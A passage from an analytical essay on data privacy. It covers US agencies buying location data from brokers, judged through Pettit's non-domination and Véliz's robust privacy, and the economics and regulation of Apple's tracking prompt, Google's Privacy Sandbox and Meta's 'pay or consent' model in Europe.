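Patel told the Senate that the purchases are consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. He may be right about the 1986 act, because it restricts what phone and email companies can give the government and most brokers fall outside it. EPIC (2026) notes that federal privacy laws generally don't regulate the sale of personal data to agencies.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would forbid agencies to buy from brokers any data they would otherwise need a warrant or similar legal process to get. The House passed it 219 to 199 in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, according to CPPA's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* (2026), a presentation published by California's privacy regulator. Montana passed its own version in 2025. A new federal bill in March 2026 combined the ban with changes to Section 702, a law on collecting foreigners' communications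 that was due for renewal. EPIC (2026) accuses congressional leaders of blocking votes on any reform. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reported in June that Congress had let Section 702 expire without a deal. The campaign groups were still asking for the ban in August.

### A power that nobody uses

Suppose an agency buys the nurse's records but no agent ever searches for her. The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to think she has still lost something. He holds that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, whether or not that person uses it. He calls this condition domination.

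Helder's (2026) master's thesis, *Non-domination as a barely fulfillable aspiration under surveillance capitalism*, illustrates Pettit's view of freedom with a Roman slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. On this view, freedom requires more than the absence of interference. The slave is unfree because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. Helder counts power as arbitrary unless it serves the interests of the people it affects and they can contest it and hold whoever has it to account.

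The purchases probably fail this test. Catching criminals may serve the nurse's interests, but she can't contest a search she knows nothing about. As for accountability, senators asked for the first DHS investigation in October 2020, and the report came out three years later. The department still had no overall policy on location data in March 2026, although the watchdog had recommended one.

The police could always have followed the nurse, but following someone day and night takes a team of officers, so they follow only people they have some reason to suspect. With a database, tracking her takes almost no effort, and the records cover the months before anyone suspected her. Even if a location record is only information, it makes the agency's existing power to question or detain people much easier to use against anyone it chooses.

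Another objection is that Pettit's condition is impossible to satisfy. The philosopher Thomas Simpson has pointed out that any large enough group could overpower an individual if its members decided to act together. If that possibility were enough for domination, nobody would be free. Pettit can answer that an unorganised crowd does not yet have power over anyone. An agency with officers, prisons and a subscription to location data is already organised, so his theory applies to it much more easily.

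Véliz goes further than Pettit's theory requires when she writes, "To impose surveillance upon someone is an act of domination." If a judge has to approve each search and a defendant can challenge it in court, the police still have power over her, but that power is checked. On Pettit's account, secret access without a warrant is therefore wrong, but there is little reason to object to a police force that follows strict rules.

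### The Amsterdam registry

Rules can change, however, and records may outlast them. Véliz's right to robust privacy is meant to cover such cases. She adapts Pettit's argument that some goods depend on what would happen in other circumstances. A friend, for example, is someone who would still help you if it became inconvenient. Véliz treats privacy as another such good, which has to survive a change in who holds power.

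Véliz's main historical example is the Netherlands, which kept careful records of its inhabitants' religion before the Second World War. In the University of Oxford's *A ticking time bomb*, she says that these records enabled the Nazis to find and murder about 73% of the country's Jews. In France, which for privacy reasons did not keep such records, the figure was about 25%. In 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but most of the cards survived. Véliz concludes that the Dutch had collected too much data and had no easy way to delete it in an emergency.

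The comparison exaggerates the effect of the registries. The Germans ran the Netherlands through a civilian administration under Nazi leaders, while part of France was unoccupied until late 1942, and France had more places to hide in or escape from. The French authorities also made lists after the invasion, including a card index of Jews that the Paris police compiled from a census in 1940. But Véliz's argument depends only on the registries having made the killers' work easier. The registries contained addresses, and officials could use them to check whether people had obeyed the order to register as Jews.

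Phone location data can reveal a person's religion almost as directly as a registry card, because it records who goes to a synagogue or a mosque. A change in law can also make such records dangerous, without any invasion. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute in New York, brokers have sold the locations of people visiting abortion providers. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, several states made the procedure a crime, so prosecutors there could use data compiled for marketing as leads.

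Like any argument from risk, this one could condemn keeping records we need, since a future tyrant could also misuse tax files or hospital notes. Véliz limits the right to "relevant possible worlds", so much depends on which worlds count as relevant. It seems reasonable to consider how much of the record the original purpose requires, as well as how likely and how bad misuse would be. A hospital needs to keep a patient's allergies on file for years, but a weather app or map service has no use for old locations.

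The philosophers Lauritz Munch and Jakob Mainz largely admire Véliz's book but question how she relates privacy to the right to privacy. She explains privacy by access, but says that the right is to robust privacy. It is natural to suppose instead that the right protects privacy itself, so that defining privacy tells us what the right protects. Munch and Mainz are not sure which approach is better, but they would like Véliz to explain how her account describes the same right that other philosophers have been discussing.

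A landlord who secretly keeps a key to a tenant's home but never uses it has not reduced her privacy, yet most people would think she has a complaint. Véliz can say that he has violated her right to privacy. A more traditional philosopher can say that he has put her privacy at risk, or that he dominates her, without changing the traditional account of the right. Both would make him give back the key and would stop an agency from holding the nurse's records without good reason. The disagreement matters more to the theory of rights than to the case against the purchases.

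### If no human looks

Defenders of large databases often reply that nobody reads most of the data. Judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that computers cannot invade privacy by sifting through it, because they are not conscious, and that their sifting keeps most private information away from intelligence officers. The philosopher Kevin Macnish accepts much of this. In his example, a woman leaves her diary in a café and half an hour later finds it with a stranger who has not opened it. She has lost control of the diary, but her privacy is intact. Macnish still thinks mass collection can be wrong because of its danger and potential for abuse.

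The reply fits the DHS purchases poorly, since agents did search the databases and one searched for his coworkers. It is more plausible for the millions of people whose records nobody looked up, because on the access account they have probably lost no privacy.

Munch and Mainz discuss a case of Véliz's in which a man sees a woman naked but is so drunk that he doesn't believe his eyes. Véliz is inclined to say that the woman has lost no privacy, because the man has formed no belief about her. Munch and Mainz think she could fairly complain that he had invaded her privacy. If they are right, privacy does not depend only on what someone comes to believe, and the fact that software has no beliefs matters less than Posner supposed.

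Software can also act on the data it processes. If a program flags the nurse because her phone was near a protest, an officer may stop her car because of the flag, even though no human has read her movements. Domination doesn't require anyone to look at the data, just as a master can dominate without giving an order. EPIC warns that the government now wants to use AI on information bought from brokers, which would make such cases more common.

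### What people stop reading

If people who fear surveillance stop reading about controversial subjects or going to protests, this chilling effect could harm democracy even if no one is arrested. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, looked for the effect in Wikipedia traffic. His 2016 study compared the readership of 48 articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of the agency's internet surveillance. Penney chose the articles from subjects on a US Department of Homeland Security list of terms to monitor, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban".

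Views of these articles fell by about a fifth after the revelations, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern. This is good evidence that something changed, but the figures are totals, so they can't be used to tell who stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 presumably raised interest in terrorism shortly before Snowden's disclosures, and some decline would have followed anyway. Readers could also have gone to other sites.

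Studies using other methods have reached similar results. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in 41 countries and found that after June 2013 people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) studied East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, used more informers in some districts than in others. They compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders and found that those with more informers still had lower trust and lower incomes after reunification. This comparison is better evidence of causation than Penney's study, but the Stasi also ruined people's careers and imprisoned them, so its effects were bound to be greater than those of a database.

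A more recent interview study by Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and their colleagues describes activists and others in Uganda and Zimbabwe who censored themselves and avoided contact with people they thought the state was watching. Such interviews can show how fear affects political organising, but not how common this is. None of these studies concerns location data from brokers. People can't be frightened by purchases they have never heard of, so the chilling effect begins only once the practice becomes known, whereas domination begins when the agency gets access.

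### The case for buying, and a proportionate rule

Location records help the police solve serious crimes. The officers in Virginia had witnesses and camera footage but no suspect until Google's data led them to Okello Chatrie. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Kagan noted some uncertainty, however, about how often the method works. Patel told the Senate that the FBI's purchases had produced "valuable intelligence".

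The police in the Virginia case had a warrant, so the case supports using location data but not using it without a warrant. A better example for the agencies is a smuggling tunnel that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2020. Bought data had shown phones moving under the Mexican border to a closed fried chicken restaurant in Arizona. Nobody could have named a suspect to a judge beforehand, because the data were the first sign of a crime. Yet the police records credited the discovery to a traffic stop. When agencies leave the data out of the record, defendants can't challenge the data.

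Intelligence agencies also have a national security argument. According to AlterNet's *'Commercially available data' creates 'dual-edged sword for US government agencies'*, a declassified intelligence report treated purchased data as both useful for spying on adversaries and dangerous to American personnel. If China can buy the records, banning only American agencies from buying them gives up the benefit without removing the danger. This is a strong reason to restrict the brokers as well as the agencies.

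Véliz thinks it is a mistake to weigh privacy against security, because surveillance tends to undermine the things it is supposed to protect. In the Gravy breach, for example, data of the kind that agencies buy to make the country safer also showed strangers which phones were inside military bases. This doesn't prove that every purchase makes people less safe, but an agency that counts the arrests and not the breaches leaves out some of the harm.

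A proportionate rule would require the same warrant for bought data as for data that the police demand. In an emergency, such as a kidnapping, agencies could act first and justify themselves to a judge afterwards. For a search like the one that found the tunnel, a judge could approve a narrow strip of the border and a limited period, and the phones' owners could remain anonymous until the agents had shown a reason to identify someone. Google followed similar steps when it answered police warrants, though officers and the company did much of the narrowing themselves. Agencies should also have to verify where the data came from, let outsiders audit the logs, delete what they do not need and tell defendants about the searches.

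The public would also have to know roughly how much data the agencies buy. In 2022 an expert panel told the director of national intelligence that the intelligence agencies themselves did not know. Sherman (2026) reports in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that the intelligence agencies published their first account of their purchases in September 2026, and he wants Congress to demand the same of federal law enforcement.

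None of these rules would take the nurse's records away from the broker. Even the FTC's order against Gravy and Venntel, which restricts the sale of sensitive locations, makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Robust privacy requires companies not to build up such records, and Google has shown that this is possible. Since July 2025 it has stored its users' location histories on their own devices. It says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in Virginia, so police investigating similar robberies will have to work without those records.

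## Apple's tracking prompt and Google's Privacy Sandbox: is tracking needed to pay for free services?

Google stopped keeping people's location histories on its own computers in 2025, and Google Maps stayed free. The advertising industry says most of the free internet could not make a similar change, because advertisers would pay less if companies recorded less about people, and services would then either get worse or charge users.

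### Free, relevant and not for sale

Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the best-known version of this argument in *Understanding Facebook’s Business Model* in January 2019. He wrote that a service for everyone has to be affordable for everyone, and that advertising makes Facebook free. He said that people who have to see advertisements want relevant ones, so Facebook sorts its users into categories by what they like and click on. An advertiser can then pay to reach, for example, people in Spain who like gardening. Zuckerberg denied that Facebook sells data, saying this would be bad for business because its advertising would lose its unique value. He added that more than 90 million small businesses used Facebook, and that most of them could never have afforded television advertising.

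The affordability argument is stronger than critics usually allow. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and less than $6 per user in the Asia-Pacific region. A single worldwide subscription price would be either too high for most Indians or too low to replace the revenue from Americans. Varying the price by country would solve part of the problem but still shut out the poorest people in each country.

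The EFF replied that Zuckerberg had offered a false choice between profiling and spam, because an ad can be relevant without profiling, like one for outdoor gear in a nature magazine. It also doubted that users wanted what Facebook was offering. In a Pew Research Center survey, 74% of adult American users did not know that Facebook kept a list of their interests, and 51% were uncomfortable with the list when they saw it. Zuckerberg had written that the "vast majority" of Europeans agreed when Facebook asked to use their data for advertising. According to the EFF, they could accept with one tap but had to go through three levels of dialog to decline.

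Facebook is right that it doesn't sell user data, and it has a reason not to, since its business depends on having data that others don't. But it let Aleksandr Kogan's quiz app take data on millions of people for free, and advertisers can learn about users without receiving a file of their data. In 2010 the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova showed that an advertiser could target an ad so narrowly that only one man fit, add a condition such as a particular sexual orientation, and infer whether he met it from whether Facebook reported that the ad had run. Facebook then tightened its rules on small audiences. On the control account of privacy, whether Facebook sells the data is irrelevant anyway, because users object to what Facebook itself does with it.

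### What people chose when Apple asked

In April 2021 Apple began requiring every iPhone app to ask before tracking its user. Apple defines tracking as linking data from the app with data from other companies' apps, websites or shops for advertising, or passing it to a data broker. Until the user agrees, an app that requests the phone's advertising identifier receives only zeros. The original prompt had two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track".

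Hunton's *Apple's iOS 14 Requires New Opt-In Consent for Advertising Identifiers* lists two exceptions to the rule, one for data that an app links only on the phone itself and one for brokers that use data solely to prevent fraud or protect security. EPIC's *Let's Not Get Competitive About Tracking Mobile Users*, which defends the prompt, notes that the prompt does not affect what a company records inside its own apps. Meta could therefore keep using its data on what people did on Facebook and Instagram.

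Meta mostly lost information about what people did after seeing an ad. Suppose a woman sees running shoes advertised on Instagram and buys a pair in the shop's own app. If both apps can read her phone's identifier, Meta learns that she bought the shoes and can look for people like her. If she refuses tracking, Meta sees only that she tapped the ad, which is often a poor guide to who will buy.

Most people shown Apple's prompt refused tracking. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) puts the share who agreed after the launch at 11% to 15%, and cites an industry average of 38% for early 2026. These figures come from app-measurement firms that do not all count the same way, so differences in method may explain part of the rise.

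Before Apple's prompt, Americans could opt out of behavioural advertising through a small icon in the corner of an advertisement. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found that only 0.23% of the advertisements in their data went to people who had done so. INFORMS's *Researchers Find that Cookies Increase Ad Revenue for Online Publishers* (2020) took this to mean that most American consumers choose not to opt out. When Apple put the question on the screen, more than four in five people said no. Europeans had earlier said yes on Facebook's one-tap screen. Because the answers to nearly the same question differ so much, neither side can treat any of them as what people really want. Apple's prompt is still the best evidence of the three because either answer took one tap, although its wording and its picture of a raised hand did little to encourage people to agree.

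### What it cost Meta, small shops and apps

Meta expected Apple's tracking prompt to reduce its revenue by $10 billion in a year (Dachwitz, 2026, *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*), about 8% of its 2021 revenue of $118 billion. Its revenue fell by 1% in 2022, in a weak advertising market, then reached $135 billion in 2023, and Facebook stayed free throughout.

Losing tracking data can hurt advertisers, especially small ones. Nils Wernerfelt and his co-authors used Meta's data to run an experiment on a small share of the advertising of more than 70,000 businesses. Meta targeted some users as usual, by predicting who would buy. For others, it predicted only who would click, which requires no records from outside Meta. The typical advertiser's cost per extra customer rose by about a third, from around $40, and the harm was greater for small advertisers than for large ones. Guy Aridor and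 his colleagues studied online shops after Apple's change and found that clicks on the affected kind of Meta advertisement fell by 37%. The shops that had depended most on Meta lost more than a third of their revenue relative to the others.

These are good studies that found large losses, and they support Zuckerberg's claim about small businesses better than his own figures did. But they measure only what tracking is worth to the business that uses it. If a shoe shop loses a customer to another shoe shop, the second shop gains the sale. Wernerfelt's experiment also compared Meta's best method with a rather crude one, and Meta has had good reason since 2021 to develop something in between.

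Free apps mostly stayed free after Apple introduced its tracking prompt. PPC Land reports that a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, which compared Apple's App Store with Google's, found that the prompt made an app 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge upfront, or about seven more paid apps in every 10,000. Another study, by Cristobal Cheyre and colleagues, found no sign that developers were making fewer apps.

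Part of the explanation may be that some tracking continued. Konrad Kollnig and his colleagues at Oxford examined 1,759 apps before and after the change and found about the same amount of tracking software. A few apps had turned to fingerprinting, which Apple forbids.

### How much a cookie is worth to a website

Newspapers, which sell much of their ad space through auctions, are a harder case than Facebook. The claim that tracking pays for journalism depends on how much more a publisher earns when bidders can recognise the reader. *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* (2023) gives estimates of the revenue lost without cookies that range from 6% to 65%, and one well-known study's estimate is below 6%.

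*Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) uses a week of sales from the websites of one large media company, covering millions of advertisements. Because readers without cookies may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the device they own, the paper combines a model of who has a cookie with a model of what each advertisement should earn. The result holds if either model is right. A cookie raised the company's revenue by about 4%, or eight cents per thousand advertisements.

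The same year, Google published an experiment in which it switched off cookies for randomly selected visitors to 500 large publishers. Johnson, Shriver and Du studied people who had opted out through the icon. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023), by René Laub, Klaus Miller and Bernd Skiera, compared sales on an exchange that serves many publishers.

| Study | What it measured | Loss without tracking |
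|---|---|---|
| Marotta and colleagues | One publisher's revenue | about 4% |
| Laub, Miller and Skiera | Prices that many publishers received | 18% |
| Johnson, Shriver and Du | Prices on an exchange, for people who opted out | 52% |
| Google | Revenue of 500 publishers, for some of their visitors | 52% |

Some of the disagreement is about whether to count what advertisers pay or what publishers receive. Several companies take a share of an advertiser's payment before the rest reaches the publisher, and some charge only when they have a user profile to work with. *Paying for Privacy* (2024) describes the 52% fall reported by Johnson and his co-authors as a fall in the prices advertisers paid, while Google cites it as a fall in what publishers received. The EFF points to a test in which the *Guardian* bought advertising space in its own paper and found that as little as 30% of the money arrived.

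Fees cannot easily explain the whole gap, though. Suppose advertisers pay $1.25 for a thousand untracked advertisements, and the publisher gets $1.00 after middlemen take a fifth. If tracking raises the advertisers' price to $2.60, which matches the 52%, but raises the publisher's revenue by only 4%, to $1.04, the middlemen must keep 60% of the price. They kept even more in the *Guardian*'s worst result, but a 2020 audit for British advertisers found that publishers typically received about half.

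Marotta and her co-authors offer another explanation: as in the bicycle example, the price falls when a precise description leaves only one advertiser interested. How often this happens depends on the publisher, and they studied only one company for one week.

The more important reason is that prices may change when every website loses the data at once. Suppose advertisers pay $2 for a thousand recognised readers and $1 for a thousand strangers. If Google hides the cookies of one reader in a hundred, advertisers can buy the other ninety-nine instead, and the hidden reader sells for half. If no website can recognise anybody, a bicycle shop that wants customers still has to advertise somewhere, and it may pay more than $1 for a thousand readers of a cycling page. An experiment on a few readers therefore measures the price gap while advertisers can still buy recognised readers elsewhere, which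 may greatly overstate what publishers would lose from a general ban.

Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*, tested this over a longer period. In September 2020 Apple blocked third-party cookies in every browser on the iPhone. Using 100,000 advertisements a month from many American websites, they compared iPhone with Android readers until autumn 2021. Revenue per advertisement fell for iPhone readers and then recovered, while it rose for a time for desktop readers, whom advertisers could still track. The data cover the price of each advertisement but not the number sold, so they cannot show total revenue. If advertisers also moved money to Android, the comparison would be slightly inaccurate.

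Kircher and colleagues suspect that the industry found other ways to follow iPhone users, so the recovery weakens Apple's claim to protect people and does not show that publishers can do without tracking. They also discuss the best evidence on the industry's side, which comes from YouTube. When American enforcement ended targeted advertising on children's videos there in 2020, creators made considerably fewer of them. In that case, advertisers had no unprotected audience to move to, and children's videos have few other ways to earn money.

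Ster, which sells advertising for the Dutch public broadcaster, voluntarily dropped tracking cookies at the start of 2020 and instead matched advertisements to the subject of the programme or page. Its online revenue that January was more than 60% higher than a year earlier. Few publishers could expect the same result, because Ster had also stopped paying intermediaries and a national broadcaster can attract advertisers more easily than a small local paper.

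A rough calculation suggests that Facebook could stay free without tracking, although Meta would lose a large part of its profit. In 2023 Meta's apps brought in $133 billion and made an operating profit of $63 billion, so at the same costs they could have lost 47% of their revenue and still broken even. A loss of 52%, the highest common estimate, would have required some savings, while a loss of 18% would have left the company highly profitable. The same 18% loss could close a newspaper that barely breaks even.

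### Do targeted offers benefit the buyer?

Facebook has an unusually good way to test Zuckerberg's claim that people want relevant advertisements. Since 2013 it has shown no advertisements to a random 0.5% of its users. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and their co-authors, some of them from Meta, asked 53,166 users, some who saw advertisements and some who did not, how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The typical answer was about $32, with no detectable difference between the two groups. The study was large enough to rule out a gap of more than about $3.

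In the experiment, people who never saw advertisements did not value Facebook noticeably less than people who did. Meta's defenders can say this shows that users give up very little for the free service, because they hardly mind the advertisements. But it also undermines the idea that people benefit from seeing relevant offers. The experiment can't distinguish indifference from a balance of annoyance and usefulness, and it did not include a group with contextual advertisements. It measured what Facebook was worth to people, so it did not address objections to having their activity recorded.

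Eduardo Schnadower Mustri, Idris Adjerid and Alessandro Acquisti compared products from targeted advertisements shown to participants with similar products found through search. The advertised products interested people more than random products did, but they cost about 10% more than the search results and came more often from sellers with poor ratings. This makes sense in an auction, where a seller with a higher margin can afford to bid more. A shopper can get the benefit without the extra cost by using the advertisement as a suggestion and then searching for similar products.

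Malika Korganbekova and Cole Zuber found that personalised recommendations on the furniture site Wayfair helped price-conscious shoppers and small sellers most. But a shop that ranks its own stock has to keep its customers satisfied, while an advertiser who buys an audience once may not care whether those people come back.

Dishonest sellers can also use profiles to find victims. Bo Bian, Michaela Pagel, Devesh Raval and Huan Tang compared American postcodes after Apple introduced its prompt and found that places with 10% more iPhone users had about 3% fewer complaints of financial fraud. iPhone users differ from others in income and age, but the gap appeared after the change, so the prompt may well have made fraud harder.

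### Google's attempt to keep the data in the browser

In 2020 Google announced that its Chrome browser would drop third-party cookies within two years. It proposed replacing them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools meant to have the browser do the profiling and reveal as little as possible to anyone else.

Under a tool called Topics, Chrome matched the addresses of the sites a person visited to a list of about 470 subjects, such as "Cycling" or "Rock Music". Google left sensitive subjects such as race and sexual orientation off the list. Each week the browser worked out the person's top five subjects. An advertising company on a page could request up to three subjects, one from each of the last three weeks, but it could learn a subject only if it had itself seen the person on a site about it. One time in twenty the browser substituted a random subject, so nobody could be sure of any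 answer. Users could see their list, delete subjects or switch the tool off, and Chrome deleted old subjects after a few weeks.

The arrangement was meant to stop companies recognising the same person on two sites. The browser picked separately for each site from the five subjects, so two sites had about a 1 in 5 chance of getting the same one in a given week and about a 1 in 125 chance of matching in all three weeks. Yohan Beugin and Patrick McDaniel tested the design on the browsing histories of about 1,200 real people and could still re-identify about 4% of them after three rounds, whereas a cookie identifies nearly everyone.

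Another tool handled ads that follow people from site to site. If a woman looked at a bicycle in an online shop, the shop could ask her browser to remember her interest. When she later opened a newspaper's site, the ad auction took place inside her browser, and neither the shop nor the newspaper was supposed to learn that she had visited both.

To count sales, the Sandbox added random noise to totals, following an idea called differential privacy. A calculation M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of results S,

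P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can tell from the result whether a particular person was in the data. With ε = 0.1, one person's presence can change the probability of any result by at most about 10%. For a simple count, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 14. A retailer with 390 sales would usually see a number within 30 of the truth, which is good enough to judge a campaign. A shop with ten sales could not tell whether it had sold anything, so strict privacy hurts small businesses most, the group Zuckerberg cited. Google let companies set ε as high as 64 while they experimented, and at that level the formal guarantee provides practically no protection.

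### Why Google gave up

Google's tests in 2024 found that publishers using its main advertising system lost about a third of their revenue without cookies, and about a fifth when the Sandbox replaced them. Rivals complained that Google would keep its records of searches and YouTube viewing while other companies lost their tracking data. Britain's competition regulator took the complaint seriously enough to supervise the plan from 2022.

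Google postponed removing third-party cookies from Chrome several times and then abandoned the plan in July 2024. In April 2025 it also dropped a proposed prompt that would have let people choose whether to allow them, and in October it retired Topics, the browser auctions and the measurement tools, citing low use as the main reason. Low use was predictable once Google kept the cookies, because advertisers had no reason to learn a more complicated system that gave them less information. The tools may have been good enough for a web where nobody could use third-party cookies, but advertisers never had to work without cookies.

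### Can private computation still steer people?

Suppose the Sandbox had succeeded. A woman in debt looks up eviction, and her browser records this at the request of the site she visited. At two in the morning, the browser auctions an ad slot and a lender wins. Nobody outside her computer knows she is in trouble, but she sees the same expensive loan at the same bad moment as she would have with tracking. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation, the wrong lies in exploiting her weakness, which doesn't require a central file. Véliz's objection to prediction also applies, because the system still infers what she will do and somebody still sells access to the result.

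In a 2022 essay on advertising technology's "new clothes", the legal scholar Michael Veale worried that such systems would redefine privacy more than they would reform profiling. In his view, the power lies in controlling the code on everyone's devices, whether or not the company sees the data. Google could have changed the list of subjects or the auction rules for billions of people with one update. That fits Pettit's idea of domination quite closely, since Chrome's users could switch a tool off but had no say over how it worked.

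Engineers have an answer, which Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth explain clearly in their 2014 textbook on differential privacy. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer and an insurer then charges a known smoker more, the study has harmed him but has not violated his privacy, because it would have reached the same conclusion without his data. Privacy technology limits what others can learn from a person's participation. It isn't designed to make the use of general knowledge fair, so the browser is not to blame for predatory loans, and stopping them requires a rule about loans.

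This is right about the technology, which still has much in its favor. A profile that never leaves the phone can't end up in a broker's files, as the hacked Gravy records did, and an agency can't buy it. On Véliz's idea of robust privacy, that is a large improvement, because a new government or owner would find no central store to take over. The answer fails only when a company uses it to claim that private profiling raises no further questions. The woman in debt has a complaint that no value of ε can address, and on the control account she may also object to the inference itself, even if only her browser made it.

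### The competition rulings

Apple also faced the problem that had stopped Google. It sells advertising in its App Store and uses its own records of what people do there to choose which ads to show them. Because Apple does not combine these records with other companies' data, the practice does not count as tracking under its own definition, and it does not have to show its tracking prompt. It instead asks for permission on a separate screen that uses the phrase "personalised advertising".

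France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, finding the system needlessly complex and harmful to small publishers, which often had to ask for consent twice. Italy fined it €98.6 million in December. Apple had already warned that lobbying in Europe might force it to withdraw the feature there, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe* (2025).

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ended its case in August 2026 without fining Apple or finding that it had broken the law. PPC Land reports that the authority accepted that Apple may protect privacy more than the law demands. It objected that Apple's prompt for other companies steered people towards refusing, while the screen for Apple's own advertising steered them towards agreeing. Apple rejected this but made seven-year commitments, monitored by an independent trustee. It must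 remove the raised hand and the word "tracking", and give app makers up to 4,000 characters, instead of a sentence or two, to explain why they want the data. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said the aim was a free and informed decision and "expressly not" higher rates of consent.

The German data protection authorities had viewed the old prompt favourably, as Apple noted in a press statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* (2026). In *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, Reuter (2026) argued that the decision forces Apple to adopt a manipulative design that clearly disadvantages users. The German publishers and advertisers who had brought the complaint were pleased, and their association ZAW (2026) sees a basis for claiming damages.

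The authority was right that Apple should not describe its own profiling more kindly than other companies' profiling. It could also have treated both fairly by making Apple's screen as blunt as the one for other companies' apps. The word "tracking" is alarming partly because it is accurate. The ICO's survey on advertising auctions found that people became much less willing to accept the auctions once they understood how they worked, so longer explanations might lower consent if they were honest. But app makers will write those explanations, and they have no reason to mention the hundreds of companies that may receive the data.

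From iOS 27.2, which Apple released in late October 2026, the new prompt is the only one in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, and app makers elsewhere in the EU can choose it. Apple's sample screen asks to "link your app activity" with data from other companies and offers the buttons "Allow" and "Reject" (Rijo, 2026, *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*). In Britain, app developers are suing Apple for £2 billion. Ann Pope, who is bringing the claim, is a former senior official at the country's competition regulator (Tsai, 2026, *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*). Apple says it follows the same rules as everyone else.

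Apps may also ask again a year after the user's last answer. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's German ATT deal lets apps re-ask users who already said no*, found in the text of the commitments that apps in Germany may ask one extra time as soon as the new prompt arrives, even if the user refused the old one. The yearly rule applies whether the user agreed or refused, but an app that already has permission has no reason to ask again. Anyone who wants to refuse permanently has to find the general switch in the phone's settings, which Apple has renamed "Allow Apps to Request to Link Your Activity Across Companies" in the EU.

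## Meta's "pay or consent": can users' agreement justify the collection?

iPhone users could refuse tracking for free. In November 2023 Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in Europe a harder choice: agree to tracking, or pay up to €12.99 a month. Meta says that the EU's highest court had approved such an offer. Regulators have spent three years arguing that people who agree on these terms have not freely agreed.

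### Three legal grounds in one year

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use personal data only on one of a few legal grounds. Meta first relied on its contract with users, treating personalised advertisements as part of the service they had signed up for. Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta because its European headquarters are in Dublin, ordered it to stop relying on the contract in December 2022. In April 2023 Meta switched to "legitimate interests", a ground that covers uses a company needs and that people's rights do not outweigh.

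On 4 July 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, undermined both grounds. The case arose from a 2019 order by Germany's competition authority that forbade Meta to combine data from different sources without consent. The judges doubted that personalised advertising was necessary for using a social network, and held that users could not reasonably expect it without their consent. They added that people who refuse must be able to get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", and Meta based its subscription on that phrase.

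Norway's regulator thought Meta was still breaking the law and asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national authorities, to step in. In October 2023 the EDPB told the Irish regulator to ban Meta from using contract or legitimate interests as the legal ground for behavioural advertising anywhere in the European Economic Area. Consent was the remaining ground, and within days Meta announced that users could either agree to the advertising or pay.

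### The fine and the third option

The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) concluded that in most cases a large platform cannot obtain valid consent if users can only pay or agree to behavioural advertising. It recommended adding a free option with advertising that uses little or no personal data, such as contextual advertisements or advertisements on subjects that users pick from a list.

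Meanwhile the Digital Markets Act had begun to apply to Meta. The law requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining personal data from different services for advertising, and to offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent version. In November 2024 Meta lowered its price and added a free option with "less personalised ads". The European Commission still fined it €200 million on 23 April 2025, for the months when users had only two options. Based on the 2024 revenue figure in Euronews (2026), the fine equalled about half a day's revenue, and the maximum would have been about €15 billion.

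The Commission did not decide whether the three-option version was lawful. Barczentewicz, in *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?*, notes that the Commission thought Meta might still be breaking the law. Under threat of further penalties, Meta changed the screens slightly in June 2025 and again in January 2026. The European Commission (2025) welcomed the January version in advance as an "effective choice".

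| Option | Fee | Data used for advertising | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Monthly | None, according to Meta | No advertisements |
| Personalised | None | Everything the user has agreed to | Behavioural advertisements |
| Less personalised | None | Almost 90% less, according to Meta | Less relevant advertisements, some of which interrupt browsing |

Consumer groups disagreed with the Commission. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), points out that the first screen still asks people to choose between paying and seeing advertisements, and only those who accept advertisements reach the choice about data. In the earlier version, a screen told them they were "all set" before they reached that choice, so most people probably never got to it. Meta has removed that screen, but it keeps people's previous setting as the default,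 which for most of them is full personalisation.

BEUC also objects to the interruptions, because having less data about a user does not force Meta to interrupt her browsing. Meta could reply that it needs more of her attention to make up for ads that sell for less. But the Digital Markets Act allows a worse service only where the drop in quality follows directly from the missing data, and a decision to recover lost income seems a rather indirect consequence.

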